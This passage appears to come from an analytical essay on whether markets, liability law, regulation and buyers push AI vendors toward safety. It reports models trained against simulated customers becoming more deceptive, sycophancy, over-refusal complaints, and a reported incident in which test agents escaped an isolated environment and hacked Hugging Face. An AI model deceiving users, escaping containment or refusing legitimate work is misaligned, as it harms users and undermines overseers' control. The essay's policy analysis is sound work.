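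For the sales setting, a model wrote competing pitches for an electronics product from its real Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on each pitch and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media settings worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

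The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new material, and GPT-4o checked their writing for deception. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and election figures each combine one trained model's gain with another's deception. The table instead pairs each gain with the deception from the same model, using only models trained the second way.

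| Setting and model | Share of contests won (50% is a tie) | Type of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

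The percentages sound more alarming than the underlying rates. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In one such pitch, the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. False posts on social media rose much more, by about 31 per thousand.

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons between an original model and its trained versions. The exception was disinformation by Llama on social media, which fell even as the model won more contests. After the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often than before, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. So competitive training can make a model less honest without making it more successful, and the trade-off that the title refers to doesn't always hold.

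Simulated customers are easier to fool than real ones. They can't return the watch case, write an angry review or look up what it is made of. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims. They also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This confirms that the pitches appeal to people who have only the text to go on, but it doesn't show how those people would react after the product arrived.

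OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings suggests that the mechanism also operates with real users. Some safeguards against it already exist. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model for the election setting, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Return visits at OpenAI

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was controversial inside the company, where staff had judged their work by whether it impressed people. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether people used it. Two years later, OpenAI was using the share of users who came back daily or weekly to help decide which version of ChatGPT to release.

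OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is partly right, since people rarely return to a tool that doesn't help them. But a count of return visits doesn't distinguish someone who came back because yesterday's answer fixed their spreadsheet from someone who talks to ChatGPT all night and can't stop.

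In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a vendor can't take rising use as a sign that its users are doing well. It could ask a sample of frequent users, some weeks later, whether they wish they had used the product less, and report their answers alongside the number of visits.

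The conflict between safety and use became more obvious after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Outside experts agreed that it handled mental health crises better than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations.

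That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant at least 10 million more people a day.

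The episode shows how a company can come to see a safety improvement as a commercial problem. People who missed the old ChatGPT said so publicly, while someone whose delusion GPT-5 had declined to encourage would have had little reason to thank OpenAI. The growth target doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe to meet it. A company can also attract users by making its product faster or more accurate, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe only one of the memo's goals. GPT-5.1, which came out the following month, did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance, but nothing published links that result to the target.

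### What buyers can and can't see

Buyers can see flattery in a conversation, but rare faults are much harder to notice, even for a business that tests carefully. Suppose a company tries out two AI agents on 1,000 tasks each. One makes a costly mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and the other once in 100,000. The worse agent has about a 90% chance of finishing the trial without a costly mistake, and the better one about 99%, so both will probably look perfect. If the company then gives its chosen agent a million tasks a year, it can expect about 100 costly mistakes from the worse agent or 10 from the better one.

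During the trial, buyers can see the price, the speed and how often the agent refuses to do something. A vendor that spends money to prevent rare mistakes has to raise its price or accept a lower profit, and buyers can't tell what they would be paying extra for.

Publishing test results also carries risks for the vendor. Anthropic issued a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company warned that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. Finding and reporting faults can make a company appear more dangerous than one that never looked for them.

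Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that customers complained that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models refused too many legitimate requests. In September 2026, Anthropic released updated versions. It said that safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session on cybersecurity. At about the same time, OpenAI, by contrast, warned customers that the safeguards on its new Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. It also limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

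Anthropic's change didn't necessarily make its models less safe, since most of the requests the old safeguards caught may have been harmless. But the 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through. Customers' complaints don't show it either, because scientists complain when their questions are blocked, but people who get help building a weapon don't report it. A vendor that adjusts its filters only in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them too far.

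### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Competition can lead vendors to launch early even when they would all be better off if everyone waited. Suppose two vendors each have a new product with a fault that would take a month to fix. Launching now costs a vendor $20 million in refunds and lawsuits. If only one launches, it also takes customers worth $40 million from the other.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
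|---|---|---|
| Vendor waits | $0 | Loses $40 million |
| Vendor launches | Gains $20 million | Loses $20 million |

The vendor does better by launching, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and each loses $20 million. If both had waited, neither would have lost anything, and their customers would have avoided the fault. Unlike in the problem of harm to strangers, the companies here would benefit from being held to a common rule.

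Anthropic used similar reasoning when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company replaced a commitment that could have stopped a release with published goals on which it grades itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also argued that one company pausing while the others continue would not make the world safer. That is plausible if customers would move to less careful vendors, but every company in the race could make the same argument, including the ones that are ahead.

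Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It did so alone, although a month earlier Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read its prospectus as saying that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The pause shows that a company can exercise restraint despite competition. However, it applies only to releases, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A company gives up less by delaying releases than by stopping development.

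Rushing also causes accidents when no one is competing for customers. Kroll and colleagues describe how the Soviet leadership demanded faster construction of nuclear power plants, and the industry ignored design flaws to keep up. On the night of the Chernobyl disaster, operators postponed a safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying power to factories rushing to meet their quarterly quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor had become. During the Cold War, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine *USS Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost the submarine in an accident.

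Both cases suggest that removing commercial competition wouldn't be enough to prevent rushed projects, because a government that wants to win a race can rush too. But Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, and many hurried projects end well, so these cases don't show how often rushing leads to disaster.

Pressure can also change the purpose of safety work. Boeing told regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX was acceptable because a similar one had worked on a military tanker. Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences between the two systems, and fatal accidents followed. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could cause serious losses. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

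Kroll and colleagues call a related pattern symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts codes, audits and documents that look like safety work without changing its product or how it makes decisions. At an AI company, this could mean publishing a long safety report when no result in it could have stopped the launch. Such a report still has some value because outsiders can find problems in it, but it can also reassure customers who assume that someone at the company had to act on its findings.

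Technology companies have shown that they can slow down when a fault hurts them directly. Engineers who keep large online services running often work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but they are reluctant to because they have to justify it afterwards.

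A chatbot vendor could set a similar budget for flattering answers. But while users leave when a service is down, flattery may bring them back, so the vendor would be acting against its short-term interest every time it enforced the limit. Kroll and colleagues argue that if safety also conflicts with a company's long-term interests, only outside pressure will make the company keep such a limit.

### Does safety win customers?

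Amodei thinks safety can help a company compete. He told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "Businesses value trust and reliability." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how responsible practices can spread through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have told them.

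He makes a weaker claim about customers, saying that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with them. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic wouldn't have had to do this if safety reliably won customers.

Anthropic's success with businesses fits his view but doesn't prove it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June 2026, and credited its early focus on business customers. Those customers may have chosen Anthropic because they trusted it more, or because its models were good at writing code. Price also matters to them. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A business that would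 switch to a cheaper model values the saving more than any extra safety Anthropic may offer.

Some safeguards have put businesses off. Anthropic initially required customers of its newest models to let it store their data so it could check for misuse. This conflicted with the customers' own safety concern, keeping their data confidential. Mowshowitz lists the requirement among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026, along with disappointing models and OpenAI's impressive Astra. The damage was limited, since Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months. In September, the company introduced a way to monitor use without storing the data.

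The prospectus contains evidence on both sides. In the passages Lansing quotes, Anthropic warns that any safety controversy or incident, "regardless of fault or frequency", could seriously damage its business, but also that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports a further warning that the company's public positions on safety could provoke disproportionate action by regulators.

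The US government, a large customer, had already reacted badly to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of other customers delaying purchases, going elsewhere or demanding extra protection in their contracts.

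A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely these risks are. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, and Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. The filing is still a useful check on Amodei's more optimistic statements, because it shows that the company thinks it could lose customers through either an accident or its own caution.

A reputation for safety may change a vendor's incentives even if it doesn't attract many buyers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that failures by its agents could damage businesses' trust. A company that has sold itself as careful has more to lose from an accident. In the earlier model, it would bear a larger share of the harm, perhaps 40% compared with 20% for a less trusted rival. It still wouldn't build the $50 million safeguard,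 but unlike its rival, it would build one that cost $30 million.

Businesses have the strongest reason to pay for safety when they would suffer the harm themselves. An airline wants an assistant that doesn't cancel the wrong flights, because its own passengers would complain and ask for compensation. A marketing agency has less reason to pay for safety in a tool that writes product descriptions. If the tool falsely describes a watch case as silicone, the agency's client makes the sale and a stranger gets the wrong case. The agency might even prefer that tool to an accurate one, as the simulated customers did.

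None of this evidence separates safety from quality, price and reputation. A vendor could test the claim more directly by offering business customers two optional safeguards, each at several prices, and recording how many buy each one. One safeguard would protect the buyer's own data, and the other would protect only people outside the business. Strong sales of the first would support Amodei's view that businesses value reliability, but would show little about whether they would pay to protect anyone else.

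## What liability, regulation and buyers change

A vendor that pays for only a fifth of the harm its product causes will leave out some safeguards that cost much less than the harm they would prevent. Courts can make the vendor pay for more of that harm, and regulators or large customers can insist on safeguards regardless of cost. Much of this pressure on AI vendors is recent, and most of plaintiffs' claims about chatbots are still unproven.

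### How product liability judges a design

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

Suppose a vendor's hiking app sends people onto trails that are closed after heavy rain. Under one of the two main tests US courts use, the app's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine*, a case against OpenAI, argue that ChatGPT fails this test. The test covers any use the vendor could foresee. A line in the terms of service telling hikers to check every route themselves won't help much if the vendor knows that hardly anyone does.

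The other test is whether the vendor could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Suppose checking each trail against the official list of closures costs $50,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of injuries. A vendor that expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm would save $40,000, so it leaves the check out. A court would compare the $50,000 with the full $200,000 and probably find the design defective. A vendor that expects such a ruling has a reason to add the check before anyone gets hurt.

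A plaintiff can also argue that the vendor failed to warn users. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, a page by AWKO Law, a law firm with an interest in such cases, says this argument depends on whether the company adequately disclosed the product's risks before people used it. A notice that "recommendations may be inaccurate" would not tell a hiker that the app ignores closures.

Vendors accused of causing harm often reply that they couldn't have foreseen it. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger for a single conversation than for the product's overall design, because a vendor with hundreds of millions of users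 can foresee that a few of them will be planning violence, even if it can't identify them.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products but not services, and US courts have usually treated software as a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a shift towards treating AI applications as products. The main ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead. She held that the app is a product so long as the alleged defect lies in its design rather than the ideas it expresses, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* explains. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that courts had already reasoned this way about social media.

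The judge ruled only on whether the case could proceed. Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

A chatbot's design can also be hard to separate from its ideas. If a chatbot tells a man that his neighbours are spying on him, the sentence expresses an idea, but the vendor's decision to train the model on users' thumbs-up ratings is part of the design. Plaintiffs in a group of California cases against OpenAI focus on the design, alleging that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without properly testing the effects of its "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims will probably fail, although the plaintiffs could still try to prove negligence. The National Law Review expects the question to reach the appeal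 courts before the end of the decade.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has answered the question through legislation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. Its recitals, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and an AI provider as a manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so the Directive would cover the trail app but not an electronic guidebook with the same mistake.

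According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the whole product. If the trail app's language model caused the accident, an injured hiker might be able to claim against both the app's vendor and the model's developer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault, even if another company built the agent.

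The rules on updates matter most for AI. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the product became defective only after it went on sale. According to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, this defence fails if the defect came from an update, or the lack of one, that was within the manufacturer's control. If the trail app checks closures correctly at launch but stops doing so after the vendor switches to a new model, the vendor could be liable for the resulting injuries. It could also be liable for later injuries if it learns of the fault and doesn't fix it.

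The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties to disclose evidence and situations in which courts will presume a defect, such as when a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence it has. Martelaro and colleagues heard about an incentive to avoid writing down hazards, which the Directive could weaken. Hiding a hazard analysis becomes riskier, but a company that never did one still has nothing to hand over.

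Two limits reduce vendors' liability. The Directive covers harm to people but not lost money, so the shopping agent's customers couldn't use it to recover what the agent spent on gift cards. ActuIA cites the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The chart also lists a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Vendors may well use it when neural networks behave strangely. It would be a poor defence for sycophancy, because a test for that has existed since 2022.

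A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, but the EU withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies behind one product. Lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

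### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

At least ten US states sued OpenAI in 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) covers the first suit, filed by Florida. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the suits by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports on California's suit. Everything in the middle column below is an allegation.

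| Suit | What the state alleges | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide; Sam Altman should be personally liable | In the separate private suit over the university shooting, that it could not have known the gunman's plans |
| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, and collected children's data without proper consent | It has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model |
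| California, 16 November | OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring | The suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified; it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports |

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that Florida's suit matters whether or not the state wins, because it probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and points lawmakers to "purported problems" they might want to prohibit. The October suits, filed four months later, fit this prediction because they raise similar concerns. But Bernard and Hendrix trace many of the claims to the states' earlier cases against Meta, which ended in a settlement in August, so the eight states may not have needed Florida's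 example.

Those eight suits are also not fully independent. The states coordinated them and used the same lawyers, and their filings share long identical passages. Eight courts will therefore hear much the same argument, and one good answer from OpenAI could defeat it in several of them.

They mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, contending that it promised safety it didn't deliver. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. A state that sues over a false promise can largely avoid the argument about products and services. But a vendor could reduce this legal risk by promising less, without making its product any safer. A law that requires vendors to publish their test results would close off that option.

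California's suit concerns a July 2026 attack by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". To prove this, the state would need evidence beyond the attack itself, such as records showing that someone raised the hazard and was told the schedule came first.

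Product liability would fit the case badly because these agents weren't part of anything OpenAI had sold and the victim was another company. California instead relies on its laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. Unlike damages, such an order can require a particular safeguard even if the vendor would rather pay for the harm.

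### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. The EU AI Act instead sets duties in advance for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and law enforcement.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Article 72 requires a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release, and the provider must use what it learns to update its risk management. Aviation follows the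 same process and has the same difficulty deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Act gives no figure, so the provider has to make the first judgment.

None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the eight areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties themselves have not changed. The separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. A company selling a hiring tool today can read what the law will require of it, but no regulator can yet punish it for failing to comply.

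Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which they can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) analyses the part on who must manage risk inside the company. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is done properly. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. A risk owner might have helped with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but only if that person could have stopped the launch.

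### Buyers, insurers, standards and auditors

Business customers can get a product changed faster than most courts can, as they did in 2026 when Anthropic responded to their complaints about refusals and data storage. But buyers press for fixes to problems they can see and problems that cost them money, so their influence can work against safeguards that protect other people.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require independent audits before they buy advanced AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. There is little evidence yet of what such purchasing rules would change.

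Insurers could reward careful vendors with lower premiums, but only if they can tell which vendors are careful. Suppose a vendor pays $1 million a year for cover, and a $300,000 safeguard would cut its expected claims from $1 million to $400,000. If the insurer can't check that the safeguard works, the premium stays the same and the vendor recovers none of the $300,000 through its premium. If an auditor can confirm that it works, the premium could fall by $600,000. Some insurers currently prefer to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

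Technical standards give buyers and courts a benchmark for judging a product, as ISO 26262 does for cars. AI standards have so far affected the timing of regulation more than the products themselves. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and one reason it gave was that the supporting standards were late.

Liability, regulation and buyers may depend most on audits, which Brundage and colleagues find weak. Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does give outsiders more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. An outsider who can read the vendor's incident log might quickly find a rare fault that someone testing only the public product would find only by luck.

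The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as the next goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for instance after a major change to the product.

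Public tests can embarrass a vendor but leave factual disputes unresolved. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October, and the testers and OpenAI disagreed about missing alerts. An auditor with access to the alert system's logs could have checked who was right.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to be careful

Vendors could stop racing each other to launch by agreeing to wait, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement.

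The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is based on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. The court will have to decide whether four people who publicly support the same idea have made an agreement.

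The law is strict because a court can't easily tell whether rivals want to wait so they can fix a fault or so they can keep selling the old product without having to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. A contribution to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition.

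Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, but Amodei's public proposal was narrower. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest their own structure for safety talks.

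Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Two vendors of shopping agents could probably share examples of malicious emails, or help a standards body write a test for them. Agreeing not to launch before March would be much riskier. A law could impose the same date on both without any agreement between them.

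### Do vendors change their products after suits or laws?

Liability, regulation and buyers often change commercial AI products, but a change that follows a lawsuit may have had another cause. These four examples vary widely in how convincing they are.

| Pressure | Change that followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 | OpenAI asked users to confirm their age and let them object to the use of their data in training; ChatGPT returned on 28 April | Very little, because the authority had published its conditions |
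| A mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and a judge let the case proceed in May 2025 | In October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s | Other lawsuits, bad publicity and a new California law on companion chatbots |
| Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 | OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August | OpenAI had been adding controls for parents since 2025 |
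| California sued OpenAI in November 2026 | None yet known; OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards | The July attack, and the state's investigation before the suit |

The Italian case is the most convincing because the authority said what it wanted, OpenAI made matching changes, and the company regained a market by doing so. Even there, nobody showed that fewer people came to harm. California's suit can't have caused the safeguards that came before it, but the prospect of a suit might have, since the state had already sent OpenAI subpoenas.

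Researchers could learn more by comparing the same product in places with and without a new rule. After 9 December, for example, they could check whether vendors fix known faults sooner in the EU than elsewhere. This would work only if vendors sell different versions in different places. If a vendor improved its product everywhere because of a European law, the comparison would show no effect even though the law had one.

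Liability is also a weaker deterrent when a vendor can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) recounts. Bidding for a licence to its technology starts at $20 million, with Disney making the first offer and hiring much of the staff. If a company has $20 million and faces claims of $500 million, the $480 million it can't pay gives it no further reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it.

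### A duty of care and the objections to it

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also argues that even if the largest vendors keep theirs, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, which a law could also cover. It cites a survey finding that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use AI.

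One objection is that companies would comply only on paper. Brundage and colleagues likewise fear that audits could become a checkbox exercise. They propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Publishing results would also help, but mainly if the vendor has to say which result would have stopped the launch.

The cost per user would also be higher for small vendors. If the required tests cost $1 million, a vendor with 800 million users would pay about a tenth of a cent per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay $50. This could drive small companies out and leave the market to the firms that states are now suing. Exempting small vendors would avoid that but could also exempt some of the companion apps the group is most worried about. It might be fairer for a public body to write the tests once and let every vendor use them.

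A strict duty could also deprive people of useful answers. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice gets 500 people to a doctor in time and seriously misleads 20. The vendor may have to compensate the 20, but it earns nothing extra from the 500, and hardly anyone sues over a refusal, so its safest course is to refuse all medical questions. Courts and regulators judging such a product therefore need to count the harm from refusals too.

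"Reasonably foreseeable" is vague. A vendor can't know in advance how much testing a court will consider enough, and it may take years of cases to settle that. But a precise list of requirements covers only the harms that lawmakers thought of. OpenAI's release process in April 2025 was quite detailed but had no test for sycophancy. Congress could combine the two approaches by setting a general duty and letting a regulator publish tests that count as evidence of reasonable care until better ones replace them.

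Such tests would need rules for what happens when a product does badly, because finding a problem isn't always enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks required assessments would probably have revealed how poorly ChatGPT for Teens handled conversations about suicide, and that may be right. But OpenAI knew about the worse self-harm results for GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing it, and relied on its tests with real users instead. A court applying a duty of care would have to decide whether that was reasonable.
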